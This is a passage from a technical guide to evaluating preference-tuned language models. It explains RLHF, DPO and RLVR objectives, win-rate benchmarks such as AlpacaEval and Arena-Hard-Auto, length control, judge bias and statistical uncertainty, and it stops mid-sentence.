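# Evaluating preference-tuned language models on calibration, factuality and robustness as well as win rate

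## What preference tuning changes and which qualities need measuring

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is for any stretch of text. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, then turn it into an assistant through several further rounds of training, one of which is preference tuning. In preference tuning, a person or another model marks one answer to a request as better than another, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. Developers usually report its success as a win rate, the share of requests on which judges prefer the tuned model's answer to a competing one. A win rate can rise whether or not the answers become less true, the model's confidence less trustworthy or its performance more fragile, so the win rate alone can't show whether any of these has happened.

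### The stages of training

The request "How many years did the Hundred Years' War last?" can illustrate the whole process. The war ran from 1337 to 1453, so the right answer is 116. Suppose a model can produce two answers. Answer A is a curt "116 years." Answer B is a paragraph that is pleasant to read but wrongly says the war lasted exactly one hundred years, cites the name as proof, and goes on to discuss Edward III and Joan of Arc.

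The starting point is the base model, which has learned only to predict text. After this question it may produce A, B or another quiz question, roughly as often as each followed such questions in its training data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is not good enough, because a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold without asserting it half the time.

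Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People, or stronger models, write example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers word by word. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's early assistant model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 requests for this stage and a team of about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). After SFT, the model answers the question instead of extending the quiz, but when asked the same question ten times, it may still answer A sometimes and B other times.

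Preference tuning starts from such pairs, and its results depend a good deal on who or what picks the preferred answer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each request. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A contractor who only half remembers the war could easily choose B.

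More recent pipelines often dispense with human labellers. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained open models on preferences from GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The four ratings were then averaged, so an answer can win despite being less truthful. If B earned 5, 5, 4 and 2 on the four scales and A earned 2, 4, 4 and 5, B would win by 4.0 to 3.75. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used no judge at this stage for their reasoning models. They took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. The larger model is better overall, but on any single question it may be wrong where the smaller one is right.

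Many pipelines then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Here the program would look for the figure 116, so A would earn the reward and B would not. The order of stages is a convention, and developers can skip some of them. For example, Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

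### From comparisons to training objectives

To learn from pairs, a training method needs an assumption about how the quality of answers turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. The reward $r(x,A)$ is a number that rates answer A by the judge's standards. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 2.0, the difference is −0.8 and $\sigma(-0.8) \approx 0.31$, so the judge prefers A 31% of the time.

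The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to one request changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine a zero point. The model also requires a strong form of consistency that real judges may not meet. As Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy*, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability of about 0.778.

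Nobody observes the reward directly, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. They minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of labelled pairs, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs. With the rewards above, the loss on this pair is 0.37 if the labeller chose B and 1.17 if the labeller chose A. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's reward relative to the other's. The loss does not depend on why the labeller chose an answer, whether for its accuracy or its charm.

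The language model itself then trains against the reward model, usually by an algorithm called PPO, which samples answers, scores them and adjusts the parameters in small steps. The objective is:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

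In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of the model's current answers. The second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those same answers, so it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. However, the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from the SFT model, not on whether its answers are correct. If the SFT model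 gave answer B four times in ten, the penalty favours keeping that rate even if B is wrong.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ takes the SFT model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, yields the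 DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of answer $y$, and the average is over the labelled pairs, as before. At the start the two models are identical, so both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose B carries the winning label and $\beta$ is 0.1. Once training has doubled the probability of B and halved that of A, the loss on this pair falls to 0.626, even though the model now gives the false answer more often.

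RLVR changes the source of the reward. The objective in *DéjàQ* (2026) has the same form as the RLHF objective, but a checked score of 0 or 1 replaces the reward model's score. Ettinger and colleagues also drop the KL penalty. According to *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), the objective with such a score reduces to the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. This rewards correctness, at least on questions with an answer key, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. If the verifier compares only the final figure, a correct number accompanied by false supporting detail also gets the full reward.

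### The qualities to measure

A win rate is the probability that a given judge prefers one model's answer to another's on a request drawn from a given set. It depends heavily on the opponent. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 base model 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to steer it. A win rate also depends on what the judge checks. A model that gives wrong dates in its answers to history questions may still have an excellent win rate among judges who do not look them up.

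The reward score is the average number that a reward model assigns to a model's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, it tracks the average log-odds of winning, so it can rank models differently from win rate, which is the average probability of winning. For example, a model whose answers lead the opponent's by 4 points of reward on half the requests and trail by 1 on the rest has an average lead of 1.5 and a win rate of 63%. A model whose answers lead by 1 on every request has a lower average lead, 1.0, but a higher win rate, 73%.

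Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. The model may express its confidence in words or figures, or evaluators may compute it from the model's probabilities. Calibration is separate from knowledge. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and attaches 60% confidence to each is well calibrated, even though it is often wrong. A model that gets 85% right and attaches 99% confidence to every answer knows more, but its confidence doesn't help users find the errors. Evaluators call a wrong answer given with 99% confidence a high-confidence error.

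Factuality is the extent to which a model's checkable statements are true. Ouyang and colleagues distinguish it from honesty, which depends on whether an answer matches what the model "believes". They measure only factuality because they see no way to determine those beliefs. A model can score well on factuality but badly on win rate if its answers are accurate but bare, like A, or if it declines to answer hard questions. Evaluators therefore need to count abstentions as well as errors.

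Robustness is how well performance holds when the wording, the subject matter or the pressure from the user changes but the right answer does not. A model may answer "116 years" when asked how long the Hundred Years' War lasted, then agree with a user who writes, "The Hundred Years' War went on for a century, didn't it?" On a test with one fixed wording, that model would score as factual. Robustness does not guarantee truth either, since a model that answers B under every wording is stable even if B is wrong.

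### What the objectives leave out

The RLHF and DPO objectives contain no term for truth, confidence that matches accuracy, or stability under rewording. RLVR rewards correctness where a program can check it, but not the other two qualities. These omissions do not show that preference tuning harms any of the three. Judges often prefer true answers, and a reward model trained on their judgments will pass some of that preference on to the tuned model, but how much has to be measured for each model.

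Zhang and Ranganath argue that everything in preference learning "should be understood through win rate". They prove that an evaluation which respects both the judges' preferences and how often each model gives each answer must be some form of win rate. Their theorem concerns what comparison data alone can support. If comparisons support only win rates, judging truth or calibration requires other evidence, such as an answer key.

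Ettinger and colleagues report scores for successive checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, which are versions saved after each training stage. The scores show that the qualities do not all change together. AlpacaEval 2 measures win rate, as judged by a language model and corrected for answer length. PopQA tests recall of short facts. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

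| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval 2 | PopQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 69.1 | 33.1 | 83.9 |
| After DPO | 78.6 | 37.0 | 80.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 31.9 | 89.0 |
| After extended reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 30.9 | 93.8 |

The models in the first and last rows have the same win rate, but the last one follows checkable instructions far better and recalls slightly fewer facts. DPO raised both win rate and recall, but instruction-following declined. Noise probably doesn't explain most of these differences, because the team found typical standard deviations across repeated runs of about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, 0.9 on IFEval and 0.2 on PopQA.

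DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.3 to 49.6, but two measures related to truth moved in opposite directions. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 55.7 to 67.9, while its PopQA score fell from 48.6 to 46.3. Neither the Tülu 3 nor the Olmo 3 table includes calibration.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the reverse on TruthfulQA. They tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on general-purpose preference data, and accuracy fell by 25% on average. Most of that drop came at the SFT step, before any preference tuning. The Tülu 3 labels came partly from ratings of truthfulness, which may explain some of the contrast, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

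More recent work also points to SFT. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. On average, post-training made the models' answers worse at telling human from machine-written German texts, but it corrected answers about the truth of negated statements that several base models had got wrong. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change in authorship judgments came during SFT. Anyone comparing only the base model with the finished assistant would have attributed that change to post-training as a whole, including preference tuning.

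## Setting up the comparison and measuring the preference gain

### Choosing the checkpoints

To measure the effect of preference tuning on a model, an evaluator compares the checkpoints saved just before and just after it. The later checkpoint must have been trained from the earlier one. If the developer kept a checkpoint for every stage, the evaluator can measure the effect of each stage in the same way. Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint shows the effect of SFT, and comparing the preference-tuned checkpoint with the RLVR checkpoint that follows it shows the effect of RLVR.

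Comparing the base model with the finished assistant gives only the sum of these steps. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of factual questions correctly as a base model, 52% after SFT, 55% after DPO and 54% after RLVR. The finished assistant is 6 points worse than the base model. Someone who saw only the first and last scores might blame preference tuning, although it recovered 3 of the 8 points lost during SFT. The sum can also hide a change completely. Olmo 3's win rate, for example, rose after DPO and then fell back to its earlier level.

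Base models are also hard to compare fairly with preference-tuned models. They have not learned to answer requests, so evaluators usually put example questions and answers in the prompt, and these examples may account for part of any difference in results. An SFT checkpoint can take the same prompts in the same format as the preference-tuned model trained from it.

When developers release only the finished model, as many do, an evaluator can train several branches from it. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They were studying Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which in practice is a repeated form of DPO. In each round, the current model writes several answers to every prompt, a stronger model rates them alongside an answer of its own, and DPO trains the current model on pairs of answers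 whose ratings are far apart. The table gives length-controlled win rates, explained below, against two versions of GPT-4. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Branch | Win rate against GPT-4o | Win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 49.6 | 2,237 |
| SFT, 3 epochs | 33.7 | 50.9 | 2,417 |
| SFT, 10 epochs | 24.0 | 39.6 | 2,076 |
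| DPO, 3 epochs | 37.0 | 66.4 | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0 | 61.4 | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6 | 64.9 | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3 | 70.2 | 3,786 |

The branches share a starting point but differ in training data as well as method. The SFT branch was trained on answers from models of 2023 and earlier, while the DNO branch was also trained on new answers from GPT-4o. Better data may therefore explain some of the 11.6-point gap between their results against GPT-4o. An extra SFT branch trained on the same GPT-4o answers would settle this, but Tsai and colleagues did not run one. They cite earlier work in which most of a gain that others had credited to AI feedback came from a stronger source of SFT answers.

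Each branch also needs an equally careful search for training settings. In this study, the choice between two learning rates changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. Two other preference methods scored below the starting model after the same short search, and the team sensibly drew no conclusion about either.

The effect of a training stage also depends on what came before it. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 18.4% against GPT-4o when DNO started from the released model, but 12.6% when a round of SFT came first. For Llama, the two results were within half a point of each other. A before-and-after difference therefore measures the effect of preference tuning on the checkpoint tested, and another SFT checkpoint might respond differently.

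### Holding the other conditions fixed

Both checkpoints should answer the same prompts, and none of those prompts should come from the training data. The evaluator should also check the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, because a checkpoint may do badly only because the template is unfamiliar. Templates can also affect measured confidence, as a later section describes. If a developer changed the template between stages, the evaluator should report the change and, if possible, run both checkpoints with both templates.

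Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Near zero, the model almost always takes the most probable word, so the win rate describes its single most likely answer rather than the range of answers users would see at a higher temperature. Tsai and colleagues used 0.001. *RainbowPO* (2024), a study of DPO variants, used 0.7 but combined it with a top-p of 0.1. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable words whose combined probability reaches the stated value. At 0.1, if the most probable word has a probability of at least 10%, it is the only candidate left. The two set-ups may therefore behave much more alike than their temperatures suggest, which is a reason to report every decoding setting.

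Answer length is harder to hold fixed because training itself changes it. DNO lengthened Llama's average answer by about two thirds and Mistral's from 1,375 characters to 7,506. Cutting the answers to a common length would damage the longer ones. It is more practical to set the same generous limit for both checkpoints and report the average length, the median length and the share of answers that reached the limit. About 5% of the final Llama model's answers reached or nearly reached its limit of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Its median answer was 2,796 characters, below the average of 3,786, so a minority of very long answers accounts for part of the growth.

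### From two answers to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard-Auto are two widely used tests of this kind. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the second. The two tests' default settings differ at almost every step.

| Step | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-Auto |
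|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Order of answers | Random for each prompt | Both orders |
| Verdict | A probability | Five grades, including a tie |
| Aggregation | Average | Bradley-Terry model |
| Optional correction | Length | Length and formatting |

**Prompts.** AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple requests from several public collections. Its documentation on PyPI (*AlpacaEval*) advises against using the test to decide whether to release a model, partly because such requests may not represent advanced use. To get harder prompts, Li, Chiang and colleagues started with 200,000 from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and sorted them into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for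 problem-solving. The team dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

**Opponent.** The opponent's answers can be stored once and reused for every model under test. The choice of opponent can change the models' ranking as well as their win rates. In the table of branches above, DPO has a higher win rate than the first two rounds of DNO when the opponent is GPT-4-0613, but a lower one than both when the opponent is GPT-4o. For a before-and-after comparison, the most direct opponent is the SFT checkpoint, since a win rate above 50% then means the judge prefers the tuned model to its predecessor. A well-known opponent helps readers compare the result with published ones, if the rest of the setup also matches.

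If two models haven't been compared directly, the Bradley-Terry model can give a rough estimate of the win rate between them. Before length control, the final DNO model beat GPT-4o on 48.3% of prompts and the starting model did so on 35.5%. The difference in log-odds is 0.53, which corresponds to a win rate of about 63% for the DNO model over the starting model. This estimate assumes that preferences are consistent across all three models, so a direct comparison is better evidence.

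**Judge.** AlpacaEval 2 has the judge output a single token naming the better answer and records the probability of each choice. Arena-Hard-Auto's longer prompt instructs the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes, then weigh helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and missing information. This may catch errors that a quick verdict would miss. However, the judge has no answer key, so a mistake in its own answer can carry over into its verdict. For example, a judge that gives the length of the Hundred Years' War as 100 years may mark down a model that correctly gives 116.

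Win rates from different judges are not interchangeable. Dubois and colleagues ran three judges over the same models and found the same ranking each time, but GPT-4-0613 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the AlpacaEval toolkit gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as judge in August 2025, while the public leaderboard, last updated in December 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard-Auto has also changed. In the set-up that bzantium (2026) contributed to the NeMo Skills evaluation toolkit, the second version has 750 prompts and uses o3-mini as both opponent and judge.

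The judge should preferably not be the model that labelled the training data. In Tsai and colleagues' main runs, GPT-4o both rated the training answers and judged the results. When Llama 3.1 70B did the rating instead, the tuned Llama model's gain against GPT-4o shrank from 13.6 points to 8.4. GPT-4o may give more accurate ratings, or it may favour a model trained on its own ratings, and a second, unrelated judge would help show which explanation is right. On Arena-Hard-Auto, Li, Chiang and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges gave a ranking that correlated at 0.965 with that of human voters, compared with 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone.

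Judges can favour whichever answer comes first. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a tuned model whose answer always came first would score 60% against an equally good model. AlpacaEval randomises the order, so the advantage averages out over many prompts but still adds noise. Arena-Hard-Auto has each pair judged in both orders, which cancels the bias within each prompt but requires twice as many judgments.

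**Ties and aggregation.** If two answers are identical, AlpacaEval gives each model half a win. Otherwise it records the judge's probability, so a verdict of 0.55 counts as slightly more than half a win. The win rate is 100 times the average of these values. Arena-Hard-Auto allows ties and distinguishes narrow from clear victories, so a clear loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model and converts the fitted strengths into win rates against the opponent. Since every model is compared with only that one opponent, the fit by itself just returns each model's weighted share of wins. It becomes useful once the evaluator adds terms for length and style.

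### What the length-controlled figure estimates

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and a short instruction can be enough to exploit this. Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with their normal answers.

| Model | Concise: raw / length-controlled | Normal: raw / length-controlled | Detailed: raw / length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
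| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |

The length-controlled figures come from a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(s + c\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)} + k\,g_x\Big)$$

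Here $s$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, and $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer to prompt $x$ minus the length of the opponent's. Dividing by the standard deviation of these differences puts them on a common scale. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less and less. The coefficient $c$ measures how much length sways the judge, $g_x$ describes how difficult the prompt is for the opponent, and $k$ sets how strongly that difficulty affects the result. After fitting the regression, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero on every prompt and averages the resulting predictions.

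If a prompt is of ordinary difficulty ($g_x = 0$), $s = -0.3$, $c = 0.8$, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is 0.61 and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.31)$, or 58%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 43%. According to the regression, the model wins most such contests because its answers are longer.

The controlled rate thus estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were the same length as the opponent's but otherwise unchanged. This comparison is hypothetical, because cutting a real answer to that length would also remove content. The loss of content can affect the controlled rate, which still ranges over 12 points for Claude 2.1 in the table, depending on the instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar effect in a version of Llama 3 8B trained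 to obey length limits, whose controlled rate varied between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed.

Correcting for length may also remove some real improvement. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains. In their experiments, length influenced judges through the amount of information. If users want that information, a length-controlled win rate understates the gain.

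The correction can also be too weak. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the opponent's, tanh is close to 1 on almost every prompt, and the regression cannot separate the effect of length from a general advantage. Dubois and colleagues restrain the length coefficient to stop developers from gaming the correction with truncated answers, so much of the benefit of length would count as quality here. This may have happened with Mistral. After three rounds of DNO, its answers were more than five times as long as before, but its raw and length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o were almost the same, at 18.5% and 18.4%.

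Still, the correction improves the ranking as a whole. It raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the evidence for an improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Evaluators should report the raw and corrected win rates and the average response length. Some tools make this difficult. EvalScope, for instance, supports only the raw rate.

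Arena-Hard-Auto's optional style control works similarly. It adds terms for length and for the density of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Each term measures the difference between two answers relative to their total, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ far more than answers of 500 and 520. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give as much detail as possible raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8. Li, Chiang and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled score through length or formatting. Asking for as much formatting as possible does still affect that score, but lowers it from 41.7 to 34.9.

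### How uncertain the win rate is

A win rate from 805 prompts is an estimate, and another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different one. If each verdict is a simple win or loss, the standard error is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.0176$$

At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.76 points and the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. With 500 prompts, the interval widens to about ±4.4 points. Verdicts given as probabilities or grades usually vary less than wins and losses, so AlpacaEval computes the error from the spread of the actual values.

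Arena-Hard-Auto uses the bootstrap instead. It draws many random samples from the verdicts, with replacement, recalculates the scores for each sample and takes the interval from their spread. An evaluator who does this should sample by prompt, keeping all the verdicts on each prompt together, because two verdicts on the same pair of answers in different orders are not independent.

AlpacaEval also prints a standard error for the length-controlled rate, but Tsai and colleagues explain that it measures how precisely the regression fits, not how much the rate would change with other prompts. In their evaluations it never exceeded 0.26 points, while the error of the raw rate reached 1.9. Two runs of the full DNO procedure, in slightly different configurations, scored 45.3% and 43.9%. This gap of 1.4 points would be almost four standard errors and look decisive if each score had an error of 0.26,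 but it is little more than half a standard error if each has an error of 1.76. To get a usable interval for the controlled rate, an evaluator can bootstrap the prompts and refit the regression on each sample.

Comparing two checkpoints calls for a further step. Both answer the same prompts, and a prompt on which the opponent is weak tends to help both. Treating the two win rates as independent ignores this and usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference. A paired analysis subtracts one checkpoint's result from the other's on each prompt and then works with the differences:

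$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad d_i = a_i - b_i$$

In this formula, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two checkpoints' results on prompt $i$, $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose both win rates are close to 50%. On 120 of the 805 prompts, the tuned model beats the opponent and the SFT checkpoint loses. On 80 the reverse happens, and on the other 605 both checkpoints get the same result. The tuned model's net gain is 40 prompts, or 5.0 points. The paired standard error is 1.75 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.5 to 8.4. Treating the two rates as independent would give a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from about 0.1 to 9.9.

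A paired analysis needs the verdict on every prompt, which summary tables omit. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run one, and they treat differences of a few points as only suggestive. AlpacaEval saves the verdict for each prompt, and its developers use paired t-tests to distinguish between models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset provides the judgments of 72 models on all 500 prompts in the benchmark of the same name.

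None of these intervals covers differences between training runs. Rerunning the same recipe with another random seed can produce a somewhat different model, and Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The paired interval is enough to support a claim about one checkpoint, but a claim that a training method works better needs several runs of each method.

### Reporting reward scores

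Training against a reward model should raise the scores it gives, so higher scores on the training prompts show little more than that the optimisation worked. Both checkpoints should answer new prompts, and a reward model that played no part in training should score the answers. Preference tuning can produce answers that its reward model overrates, such as a confident paragraph with a wrong date. A second reward model is less likely to overrate the same answers, especially if its training comparisons came from different people.

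Software for DPO may also record a "reward" during training, which is only the term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the DPO loss. If the gap in this reward between preferred and rejected answers grows, training has made the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, but this is not independent evidence that the model's answers have improved.

The report should also state how far the tuned model has moved from the SFT model it started from, measured by the same KL divergence that the RLHF penalty uses. An evaluator can estimate this by sampling answers from the tuned model and averaging the difference between their log-probabilities under the tuned and SFT models. If an answer has a log-probability of −80 under the tuned model and −95 under the SFT model, it contributes 15 to the average. Reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar answers, so a given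 gain in reward is more trustworthy when the divergence is small. Longer answers tend to increase the total, so the per-token figure is worth reporting too. Some methods train in rounds. DNO, for example, takes the latest model as its new reference at the start of each round, so the evaluator has to measure the divergence from the original checkpoint to get the full change.

The Bradley-Terry model converts a reward difference, which is hard to interpret by itself, into a predicted win rate. If the tuned model's answer scores 0.5 higher than the SFT checkpoint's, the predicted probability that a judge prefers it is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. A difference of 2 corresponds to about 0.88. Because average reward and win rate can rank models differently, the evaluator should convert the difference on each prompt first and then average the probabilities. The rewards must also be on the scale that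 the reward model learned from comparisons, because a difference of 0.5 no longer corresponds to 0.62 if a developer has rescaled them.

Even on the right scale, the prediction may not match how people vote. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges' stated or computed probabilities with the way a panel divided on each pair of answers. Without special training, Gemma 2 9B missed the panel's split by an average of 9 to 14 points, and Qwen 2.5 7B by 17 to 22. The panel consisted of Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas, so these figures do not directly measure agreement with people. An evaluator who reports a converted win rate should check it against real votes on a sample of prompts.

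### What one ranking hides

An overall win rate averages over users and tasks, so a model can lead overall even when one group clearly prefers a different model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary models. People who write in English prefer model 1 to each of the others 80% of the time. People who write in Spanish prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each 80% of the time. If 70% of the votes are in English, model 1 wins 62% of its contests with model 3 and comes first overall, even though people who write in Spanish usually prefer model 3 to model 1. The Spanish preferences also form a cycle, which no single ranking can represent.

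The alternative that Khalaf and colleagues propose is a lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing among models. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no single rival beats the resulting mixture on average. They show that it can change sharply when the balance of groups shifts a little. Their robust lottery instead maximises the result in the worst case:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\; \min_{q}\; p^\top M q$$

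Each matrix $M$ holds the margins of victory between models in one group or mixture of groups, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all mixtures the evaluator considers plausible, and $q$ is the strongest opposing lottery. The team applied both methods to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), divided into four groups by prompt language. The maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and had a substantially higher win rate in its worst group.

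The balance of tasks matters in the same way. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, coding made up 26% of new prompts, creative writing 12% and mathematics 7%. The shares of coding and hard prompts had grown since April 2025. A model that is good at coding could therefore rise in such a ranking without any change to the model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Leaderboard Hacking* that leaderboards with open voting are also vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

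An evaluator comparing two checkpoints can report the win rate for each language and type of task next to the overall figure, and highlight the lowest. Small groups give imprecise results, however. With 80 prompts in a group, the 95% interval around a win rate of 50% extends 11 points either way, so confirming an apparent loss in one language may require more prompts.

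## What win rates and reward scores reward and what they predict

The best argument for using win rates is Zhang and Ranganath's theorem, mentioned earlier. It places two conditions on any evaluation that turns comparison data into a single number.

The first condition is that when there is only one prompt and each model always gives the same answer to it, a model's score must rise whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer its answer. The second is that the score must weight each answer by how often the model gives it. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, its score must be 0.6 times the score of a model that always gives A plus 0.4 times the score of one that always gives B. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents' answers.

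The proportionality condition breaks any evaluation down into single prompts with single answers, and the preference condition then fixes what each of those cases can contribute. The only evaluations left have this form:

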